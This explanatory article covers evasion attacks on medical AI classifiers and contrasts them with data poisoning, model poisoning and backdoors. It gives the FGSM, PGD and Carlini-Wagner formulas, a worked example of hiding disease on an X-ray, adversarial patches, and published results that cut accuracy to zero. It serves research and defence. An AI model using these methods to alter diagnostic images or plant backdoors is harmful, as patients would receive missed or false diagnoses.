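# Evasion attacks on medical AI: altered inputs that change a trained model's answer

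## What is an evasion attack, and how does it differ from tampering with training?

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. In medicine, the input may be an X-ray, a heart tracing or a patient record, and the model may miss a tumour or report a disease that the patient does not have. The attacker does not change the model's training data or its weights (the numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute every answer). Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation, which is often too faint for a person to notice.

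Attacks on training happen earlier than evasion attacks. The attacker corrupts the model's training examples or its weights, and the damage affects every hospital that installs the model. The two kinds of attack require different access and leave different evidence. A backdoor attack is a hybrid that requires the attacker to interfere during both training and use.

### From an X-ray to a diagnosis

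A chest X-ray classifier uses the brightness of every pixel to compute a score, for instance between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of disease. Someone has to pick a decision threshold, and the classifier reports disease when the score is above it and no disease when the score is below it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier reports as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it reports as healthy. Accuracy is the share of all patients it gets right.

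Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, measured the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity on 1,961 X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Two thoracic radiologists had labelled 1,231 of the films remarkable (they showed something abnormal) and 730 unremarkable. The software scored each film for 85 kinds of finding and, after rescaling, used the highest score for the whole film, according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. With the threshold low enough to catch 99.9% of the remarkable films, the software cleared only 179 of the 730 unremarkable ones, a specificity of 24.5%. At 99.0% sensitivity it cleared 344 (47.1%), and at 98.0% it cleared 385 (52.7%). It missed about one remarkable film at 99.9% sensitivity, 12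 at 99.0% and 25 at 98.0%. The films missed at 98.0% included one showing a tumour and another showing a central venous catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein, both of which the software flagged at the two higher sensitivities.

The answers for those two films changed between settings because their scores lay between the two thresholds, though the films themselves stayed the same. In an evasion attack, the threshold stays the same and the image is changed just enough that its score falls below it. How hard this is depends partly on how the classifier combines its scores. If the classifier goes by the highest of 85 scores, hiding disease means lowering every score that is above the threshold, while causing a false alarm means raising only one.

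Accuracy is a poor guide to any of this. Calculated from the Danish counts, it rises from about 72% at the strictest setting to 80% and then 81%, because false alarms fall faster than misses increase. Over the same settings, the number of missed films grows from one to 25. Accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. A program that called all of these films remarkable would be right 62.8% of the time.

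AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a diseased case scores above a healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which can make it misleading when someone is tampering with them. If an attacker lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but sensitivity at the hospital's fixed threshold might fall sharply. If the attacker lowered the scores of diseased cases and raised those of healthy ones, AUROC could fall below 0.5, or even to 0. A figure for the damage done by an attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses and, for accuracy, what the threshold was.

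### The alarm threshold

A hospital might also run a detector, a separate program that screens inputs for signs of tampering before anyone sees the classifier's answer. The detector gives each image its own score and flags the image if that score reaches an alarm threshold. To make a diseased patient's film pass as clear, an attacker then needs a single perturbation that lowers the classifier's score below the decision threshold and keeps the detector's score below the alarm threshold. Published success rates often count only whether the perturbation changed the classifier's answer.

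Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more altered images but also stops more genuine ones, and nearly all the images a hospital handles are genuine. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would interrupt ten of every thousand genuine examinations.

### Four attacks on one classifier

The usual taxonomy of attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first divides attacks by whether they occur during training or during deployment, when the trained model is used on new cases. It then lists what an attacker may control or have access to: the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment (which NIST calls "testing data") and the ability to send queries. The list also has a sixth entry, the label limit, which is a restriction on attackers who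 can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels.

Applied to the chest X-ray classifier, the scheme gives four cases.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | What changes | Patients affected | What an audit could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, often with its labels | Training examples and, through them, the weights | All patients, one group, or a chosen few | Wrong labels or odd images in the training data; lower accuracy if the attack is broad |
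| Model poisoning | Training, including supply of the model | The weights, or the updates that form them | The weights | Anything from a few to all | Nothing in the central training data; perhaps a trace in the weights |
| Backdoor | Training and deployment | Part of the training data, and later inputs | Training examples, the weights, and later the marked inputs | Those whose images carry the mark | Marked images in the training data, or a trace in the weights |
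| Evasion | Deployment | The input | The input alone | One for each altered image | Nothing in either |

The crudest form of **data poisoning** is label flipping, in which someone marks X-rays that show pneumonia as healthy before training begins. When many labels are flipped indiscriminately, the harm shows up in ordinary testing. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a simple linear model trained on pictures of handwritten digits lost about seven percentage points of accuracy when 20% of the labels were wrong, though a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost less than one. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes a similar effect in medical imaging, where a retinal-scan classifier's accuracy fell significantly after the experimenters relabelled random scans of drusen (deposits under the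 retina) as healthy.

Narrow poisoning is much harder to detect. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an experiment on an acoustic vehicle classifier in which 48 flipped labels, 0.5% of the training set, made the model classify trucks as cars 95.7% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper explains that getting every case in a class wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the cases, here about 3%. The 48 labels are a small part of the training set but equal roughly a sixth of a class that size. The same limit on lost accuracy applies when the class is a rare disease. Vassilev and colleagues say that routine performance monitoring usually catches broad poisoning, but they call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

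Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that an attacker would need 100 to 500 poisoned examples to compromise a hospital's model, whatever the size of the training set. They imagine an insider who slips 250 images into a million, after which a radiology model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The paper's eight attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the delays before discovery, commonly six to twelve months, are the researchers' own estimates. Their distinction between the two kinds of attack is still sound. Poisoning puts the error into the model's weights, where it recurs for every patient who fits the pattern, whereas an evasion attack manipulates particular inputs when the model is used.

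In **model poisoning**, the attacker edits or supplies the model's weights instead of altering the training data. This can happen through the supply chain, when a hospital or vendor builds on a model that someone else has already corrupted. It can also happen in federated learning, where several hospitals train a shared model by sending updates to a central server while keeping their patients' data on site. A compromised member can send malicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues note that degrading such a model for everyone usually requires control of a large share of the members. Planting a narrow fault requires fewer, but most backdoors introduced this way fade if the compromised members stop taking part regularly. Auditing the central training data doesn't reveal model poisoning, and inspecting the weights is laborious. One general method requires training thousands of comparison models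 before it can check a single suspect model.

An attacker who plants a **backdoor** trains the model to respond to a trigger, a mark that the attacker will later place on chosen images. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) built a backdoor into a chest X-ray classifier that looks for 14 diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 films. They put a black square of three by three pixels on 40% of the training images and labelled those images with a disease of their choosing. At its best point in training, the model then reported that disease with at least 90% confidence on 99.8% of marked films that did not show it. The comparison figure for clean data was 27%, with a wide spread, so the trigger accounts for most of the 99.8% but not all of it. On unmarked films the AUROC was 0.85, the same as without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary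 patients would have accepted it. Using the trigger rarely also keeps the backdoor hidden. With the mark on one film in a thousand, the AUROC across all films stayed at 0.85, and it dropped to 0.76 only when one film in ten was marked.

A much smaller share of poisoned images may be enough. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) marked 1% of a set of 4,708 chest X-rays, about 47 images, and the trigger then worked 98.9% of the time, with accuracy on clean images unchanged. The images were 28 by 28 pixels and the network was small and purpose-built, so the result does not carry over directly to a clinical system. Testing the claim by Abtahi and colleagues would require varying the size of the training set while holding the number of poisoned images fixed, which neither experiment did.

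Tamang focused mainly on the audit, which examines how the trained network represents each training image internally and searches for images that stand apart from others with the same label. On the X-rays, the audit ranked poisoned images above clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. On a standard set of everyday photographs with 10% poisoned, its AUROC fell to 0.545, barely better than chance, although the trigger worked 97.2% of the time. Part of the failure occurred because one of the audit's two tests flags a group of images only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. In a set with ten equal classes, moving a tenth of all images into one class makes the poisoned images about half of that class. The audit also requires the full training set and access to the network's internal workings. Nwadike and colleagues think a realistic defender would have at most the model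 and a small validation set.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. But they also note that an attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoned data, either by controlling the source code, particularly when a developer outsources training, or through model poisoning. It is harder to avoid altering the later images, because a trigger does nothing until it appears on a patient's image. If the trigger is a characteristic patients already have, such as membership of a demographic group, nobody has to alter those images, but the attack is then closer to what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning.

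An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without tampering with its training. The attacker must be able to change the image somewhere between the patient and the classifier, or change what the scanner records. Each altered image affects one patient. Even a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many different images, harms only patients whose images have had it added. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) studied such patterns on chest X-rays in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*. An auditor would find the hospital's weights identical to the developer's copy and the training data in order. The auditor could attack the model to measure how easily altered images cause errors, but this would not show whether an attack had already taken place. The only direct trace is the altered image, if the hospital has kept it.

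An altered image's appearance is not enough to identify which attack produced it. *BAPLe++* (2026), a study of backdoors in medical image models, uses a trigger that includes a layer of noise as faint as many evasion perturbations. A backdoor trigger works because the model learned to respond to it during training, whereas an evasion perturbation exploits a model whose training was not tampered with. In Tamang's results, the same square produced the wanted label 98.9% of the time on the poisoned X-ray model, but only 2.9% of the time on a model trained without it.

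Poisoning can do more harm for the same effort, because one intrusion can affect every later patient. But Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs access to the training process. An evasion attacker has to alter each image separately, but can start long after the developer has finished training the model.

### Knowledge, aim and size of the change

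Evasion experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights and can at most send queries and see the answers. Some systems return a score, which shows how close an image is to the decision threshold, while others return only the label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or data similar to the training set.

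In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy risks in medical AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) match these levels of access to people and organizations. Patients and clinicians typically have black-box access, and clinicians can usually send queries because their work involves getting predictions from the model. A company that hosts the model for a hospital may have white-box access. Insurers may have the strongest financial motive but little access, so they would probably need a partner. White-box results therefore describe the worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues defend studying them for that reason.

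The attacker's aim matters as well. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted one only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. For a classifier that reports only "disease" or "no disease" the two coincide. For one that sorts films into normal, COVID-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia they come apart, because an untargeted attack may turn COVID-19 into viral pneumonia, and the patient still gets a doctor's attention. (In "targeted poisoning" the word has another sense: it refers to the choice of victims.)

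The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. It limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. In a 299-by-299-pixel image, all 89,401 pixels can change at once, each by no more than ε. The three-by-three trigger, by contrast, turns nine pixels fully black and leaves the rest unchanged.

Studies state ε on different scales, so their numbers are easy to misread. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in whole grey levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Many experimenters divide these values by 255 before giving the image to the model, as in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, so that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Multiplying ε by 255 converts it back to grey levels. An ε of 1/255 (about 0.004) is one grey level, 0.01 is about two and a half, and 8/255 (about 0.031), the noise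 limit in *BAPLe++*, is eight. If a study rescales its images to run from −1 to 1 instead, one grey level becomes 2/255. Heart tracings and laboratory values have no grey levels, so ε needs a different unit for them.

### Early history

Evasion attacks predate the neural networks that now read X-rays. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but practical work began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past the linear classifiers then used as filters, for example by padding a message with words typical of honest mail. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues independently showed that more complex models could also be evaded, though some researchers had hoped these would be more resistant. Biggio's group attacked linear classifiers, support vector machines and small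 neural networks, while Szegedy's attacked deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". Both groups used gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's output fastest, and both needed white-box access to compute them.

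## How is a perturbation that crosses the decision threshold computed?

A developer trains a classifier by adjusting its weights until it makes few errors on the training images. An attacker who knows those weights can use much the same procedure, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the image until the classifier gets it wrong. The NIST taxonomy treats such white-box evasion as an optimisation problem with an objective, such as a changed label, and a measure of the distance between the altered image and the original.

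### The problem the attacker solves

Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is, and this number is the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If a film shows disease and the model puts the probability of disease at 0.82, the loss is 0.20. At a probability of 0.10 it is 2.30. The attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most while staying within the budget:

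maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the perturbation, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The correct label is y, the model's weights are θ, and L is the loss. The altered image x + δ must be valid, so every pixel must stay within the range from black to white. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) used this formulation to attack classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions.

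The attacker raises the loss on a diseased film, which lowers its score, and then checks whether the score has fallen below the decision threshold, which doesn't appear in the formula. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) sets out the standard definition, under which an attack succeeds when a wrong class gets the highest score. With two classes, that amounts to a threshold of 0.5, but a hospital may well have chosen a different one.

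The limit ε is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. A pixel limit also doesn't ensure that an altered X-ray still shows plausible anatomy. Even so, according to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), most attack studies on chest X-rays define the change directly in terms of the image's pixels.

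### The gradient with respect to the image

Nobody has a formula for the best perturbation of a deep network, so attackers search for it with gradients. During training, developers lower the loss using its gradient with respect to the weights. This is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the image stayed the same. Attackers keep the weights fixed and raise the loss using its gradient with respect to the input, which has one slope for each pixel and shows how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards from the loss through the network's layers, can compute both gradients.

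For very small changes, the effects of the pixels simply add up. If gᵢ is the slope for pixel i, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , with one term per pixel. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, and the best choice is always to move the pixel by the full ε in whichever direction its slope favours. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

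x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The altered image is x′, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the slope is exactly zero), so a pixel with a small slope changes as much as one with a large slope. The budget limits each pixel separately, so changing the less important pixels by a smaller amount would not allow larger changes to the others.

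If a model has more than two classes, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a logistic classifier, a simple model that turns an image into a probability. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then sums the results and a constant. The total is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 0.5.

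Suppose a diseased patient's film has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, with values from 0 to 1. Every weight in the model has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the film gets a log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. For this film, FGSM at ε = 1/255 increases the loss by darkening every pixel with a positive weight by one grey level and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by one. Each change lowers the log-odds by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. Together they lower it by 50,176 × 0.01/255, or about 1.97, so the log-odds falls to −0.47 and the probability to about 0.39.

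Random changes of the same size barely change the log-odds. If each pixel goes up or down by one grey level at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift in the log-odds (one standard deviation) is 0.01/255 times 224, the square root of the number of pixels (50,176), which is about 0.009.

| Change to the film | Log-odds | Probability of disease | Answer at threshold 0.5 | Answer at threshold 0.3 |
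|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.82 | Disease | Disease |
| Random, 1/255 per pixel | 1.49 to 1.51, typically | 0.82 | Disease | Disease |
| Aligned with the weights, 1/255 per pixel | −0.47 | 0.39 | No disease | Disease |
| Aligned with the weights, 1.2/255 per pixel | −0.86 | Just under 0.30 | No disease | No disease |

The aligned change is 224 times as effective as a typical random one, and that factor grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, the aligned shift is ε × m × n, so the same ε produces a larger shift in a larger image. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that to change a linear classifier's answer, the overall size of random noise must be roughly √n times that of the smallest successful perturbation. When they confined the search to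 a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation had to be only ten times the minimum, which is still much smaller than the random noise required. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs that withstood at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change. A hospital that tests its classifier on grainy or noisy films therefore learns little about how it would respond to an attack.

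The ε needed also depends on the threshold. The film's probability drops below 0.5 at an ε of about 0.76/255, but it takes about 1.2/255 to drop below 0.3. A lower threshold therefore makes disease a little harder to hide, but it also makes a false alarm easier to cause. For a healthy patient's film with a log-odds of −1.5, or a probability of 0.18, raising the probability above 0.5 also takes 0.76/255, but raising it above 0.3 takes only 0.33/255.

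Real images complicate the calculation slightly. A pixel that is already fully black can't get darker, so a large black border on a film limits the changes an attacker can make. An 8-bit file also holds only whole grey levels, so an attacker who wants the effect of 0.76/255 would have to change about 76% of the pixels by one level and leave the rest unchanged. For the effect of 1.2/255, about a fifth of the pixels would have to change by two levels and the rest by one, so the true ε would be 2/255. Carlini and Wagner round their altured images to whole grey levels before counting successes. If rounding spoils an attack, they repair it by adjusting single pixels. They note that earlier work had largely ignored the problem.

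Goodfellow and colleagues ran a version of this example on real data, with a logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the altered ones. The ε was large, a quarter of the full range, though people can still read the altered digits. For a logistic classifier, FGSM is exact, so no other perturbation within the same ε does more damage. The pattern it added was just the signs of the weights, and a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

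### How far this carries over to deep networks

A deep network behaves like the logistic classifier only near the image at which the attacker measured its slopes, because the slopes change further away. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linear approximation is often accurate enough, since developers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. They proposed this near-linearity as the main explanation of adversarial examples, whereas earlier explanations had suggested extreme non-linearity.

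The evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a path in the FGSM direction meets more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial version and found that the network's raw score for the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

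These findings can both be true, because a path may cross many regions with slightly different slopes and still be nearly straight overall. The linear approximation then helps explain why small changes add up, but it isn't reliable for calculating the exact ε at which a particular film will cross the threshold. Fawzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their square-root rule extends to non-linear classifiers, provided the boundary between the classes doesn't curve too sharply.

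### Many small steps

FGSM measures the slopes once, at the original image, and then moves every pixel by the full distance ε. Suppose that darkening one pixel lowers the disease score for the first third of a grey level and raises it after that. At ε = 1/255, FGSM darkens the pixel by a full level and overshoots. An attacker who moves a fraction of a level at a time, and measures the slopes again after each move, can reverse direction when the score starts to rise. Small steps also let a pixel's total change be anything between −ε and +ε, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel by exactly −ε or +ε.

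Kurakin and colleagues proposed the iterated version of FGSM. Its best-known form is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The image after k steps is xₖ, and α is the step size, usually smaller than ε. Π is projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel started at grey level 100 and ε is one level, projection turns a value of 101.3 into 101. The method is called projected gradient "descent" (PGD) because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing on the loss. PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image, and a thorough attacker repeats it from several starting points and keeps the best result.

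On the logistic classifier, PGD gains nothing over FGSM, because the signs of the slopes never change and both methods end at the same point. On deep networks, PGD can be much stronger. Ma and colleagues attacked a chest X-ray classifier with a budget of only 0.3/255. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 16% with FGSM, and to 0.6% with PGD. (Rounding to whole grey levels would erase a change that small, so the comparison is more informative about the two methods than about files that an attacker could save and send in 8-bit form.) Mądry and colleagues saw a smaller gap on a network that they had trained to resist attack. At 8/255, its accuracy on small colour photographs was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. They say that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds much the same adversarial examples as PGD. The chest X-ray result suggests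 that how small ε must be for this to hold depends on the classifier.

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images to see whether a better search could find perturbations with a higher loss. The perturbations were very different, but their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

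Croce and Hein found that PGD often misses perturbations that would change a model's answer. One reason is its fixed step size, which experimenters may choose badly. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. They combined two versions of it with two existing attacks of different kinds into a standard test called AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers designed to resist attack. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. Any published accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit, because a stronger search may succeed on some of the images where the one used failed.

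### The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner

Cross-entropy is the other weak point that Croce and Hein identified. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When the model is very sure of the right answer, softmax flattens out, so changing any pixel hardly changes the loss. In the logistic example, the slope of the loss for each pixel is the pixel's weight multiplied by −(1 − p). At p = 0.82 that factor is −0.18, which is harmless because FGSM and PGD use only the slope's sign. At a log-odds of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1. The slope and its sign are then 0, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged.

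A classifier can look resistant to attack only because its gradients have vanished. Croce and Hein took a published model on which PGD was ineffective because nearly all the gradients had vanished, and divided all its logits by a constant. This left the model's answers unchanged but restored the gradients, and PGD then measured the model's weakness much more accurately.

Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by working with the logits directly. For an attacker who wants class t, their loss is

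f(x′) = max( M(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zₜ(x′) is the logit of the wanted class and M(x′) is the largest logit among all the other classes. The difference between them is the margin by which the wanted class is losing. The attacker tries to make f as small as possible. Once it is below zero, class t has won. The constant κ (kappa), which is zero or positive, sets how large a lead the attacker wants before the search stops trying to increase it. For an untargeted attack, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the attacker instead compares the logit of the correct class with the largest of the others and needs any one of them to overtake it.

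With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds. In the worked example, this margin starts at 1.5 against the attacker and ends at 0.47 in the attacker's favour. With κ = 0, the search aims for a threshold of 0.5. If the clinical threshold is 0.3, the attacker needs a lead of 0.85 to get below it and can set κ to that value.

In its original form the attack doesn't fix ε in advance. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

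‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The constant c sets how much weight the wrong answer gets relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the image barely moves and the answer stays correct. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than it needed. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works.

They compared seven loss functions on handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target. The margin between logits succeeded every time, with an average perturbation size (the square root of ‖δ‖²) of 3.47. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but with an average size of 4.35. The same margin calculated from probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases. They attribute this to the slope of a loss based on probabilities, which is about one millionth near the original image and about one half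 near the adversarial one, so no single value of c works throughout the optimization. Logits change at a much steadier rate. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends objectives based on logits for the same reason.

Medical papers often use "CW" for a slightly different attack. Ma and colleagues, following Mądry and colleagues, put the margin loss into PGD and keep the fixed limit ε. This gives the classifier's accuracy at a given ε, whereas the original attack gives the size of the smallest change it could find. The choice of loss made little difference on the chest X-ray classifier at 0.3/255, where PGD left an accuracy of 0.5% with the margin loss and 0.6% with cross-entropy. It matters most for classifiers that are extremely confident or whose designers have tried to hide the gradient.

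### Patches

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack each compute a perturbation for one particular image, which the attacker must have in digital form. The perturbation is faint and covers the whole image. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, like a sticker, that covers a small area and works on images the attacker has never seen.

In the worked example, turning a mid-grey pixel fully black or white shifts the log-odds by 0.005, so changing 300 such pixels can shift them by 1.5 and bring the film down to the 0.5 threshold. Those pixels would fill a square about 17 pixels wide, or only 0.6% of the image. But the black and white pixels have to match the signs of the weights underneath them. If someone moved the square slightly to one side, and the signs there followed no pattern, most of its effect would cancel out, as with random noise. Deep image classifiers commonly use convolutional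 layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. A pattern that affects these layers in one corner can therefore affect them in another, so an attacker can try to optimise a pattern that works in different positions.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed how to do it in *Adversarial Patch*. They look for the patch p that maximises

E[ log Pr( t | A(p, x, l, r) ) ]

The function A rotates and resizes the patch p according to r, then pastes it onto an image x at location l. Pr is the probability that the classifier then gives to the target class t. E is the average over many randomly chosen images, locations, rotations and sizes. In practice, the computer pastes the current patch onto a random image in a random position, calculates the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels, adjusts them slightly, and repeats with new images and positions. Changes that help only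 against one background average out over these repetitions. There is no ε because the patch may take any colours.

In one demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the experimenters put a printed patch on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch that must work across many images and positions has to be considerably larger than one made for a single image and position. A patch that succeeds on average can still fail in particular placements, and the printed version worked best within 20 degrees of upright.

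Brown and colleagues think patches work because a classifier that must give one label to a cluttered photograph learns to pick out the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. This explanation fits chest X-rays less obviously, since the classifier isn't choosing between objects, but the method still works on them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) applied it to classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, optimising each patch over the whole training set.

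To check whether any large foreign object would have worked as well, they also pasted in, at the same scale, an ordinary image that the classifier strongly associated with the wrong answer. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 92.1% with the ordinary image and 0% with the optimised patch. Despite the high accuracy, the ordinary image reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.54, close to chance, so pasting something over the film did a lot of damage to the ranking by itself. The optimised patch reversed the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.

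Since a patch is visible, an attacker may want to disguise it. Brown and colleagues required the patch to stay close to a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effect. In medical images, the disguise could be a natural artefact. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) cites earlier work in which patches resembled artefacts such as an obstruction in front of the detector or a scanner defect.

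## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when the attacker knows the model?

An attacker who knows a medical image classifier's weights can usually cut its accuracy from around 90% to nearly zero by changing pixels by a few grey levels or less. Published losses, however, range from one percentage point to almost a hundred. Much of that range comes from differences in how strong the attacks were and which images the experimenters counted, so two published figures are seldom directly comparable.

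### Three classifiers attacked in 2018

Finlayson and colleagues released their experiment in 2018, the year the US Food and Drug Administration first allowed an image-reading algorithm to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. They built three classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) serious enough to need referral, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For each, they took ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public collections of medical images. They didn't tune the training settings, because the classifiers already performed respectably.

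They made the faint perturbations with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. They also tested the optimised patches from the previous section, with ordinary pasted images as a control. They then repeated both attacks without using the target's weights, by computing the perturbation or patch on a separately trained model with the same architecture and applying it to the target. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

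| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, weights known | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| PGD, transferred from the second model | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Ordinary image pasted in | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Optimised patch, weights known | 0.3% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
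| Optimised patch, transferred | 3.9% (0) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.4% (0) |

An accuracy of 0% is much worse than guessing, which would get about half the cases right with two possible answers. The attacked classifiers labeled every diseased patient in the test as healthy and every healthy patient as diseased. Their average confidence also rose, from between 90% and 96% on unaltered images to 100% on the attacked ones, so a hospital that sent only uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors.

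Some of the lost accuracy came from covering part of the picture. In the control, an ordinary pasted image lowered the retinal classifier's accuracy by 12.5 points and the skin classifier's by about 20, compared with more than 87 for the optimised patches.

Accuracy alone understates the effect of the transferred attack on the skin classifier. The classifier still got 37.9% of the photographs right, but it scored a melanoma above a harmless lesion in only 7% of pairs. Both can be true if most scores end up on the same side of the decision threshold. For example, if every harmless lesion scored 0.4 and every melanoma 0.3, the classifier would rank every pair in the wrong order but still get all the harmless lesions right at a threshold of 0.5.

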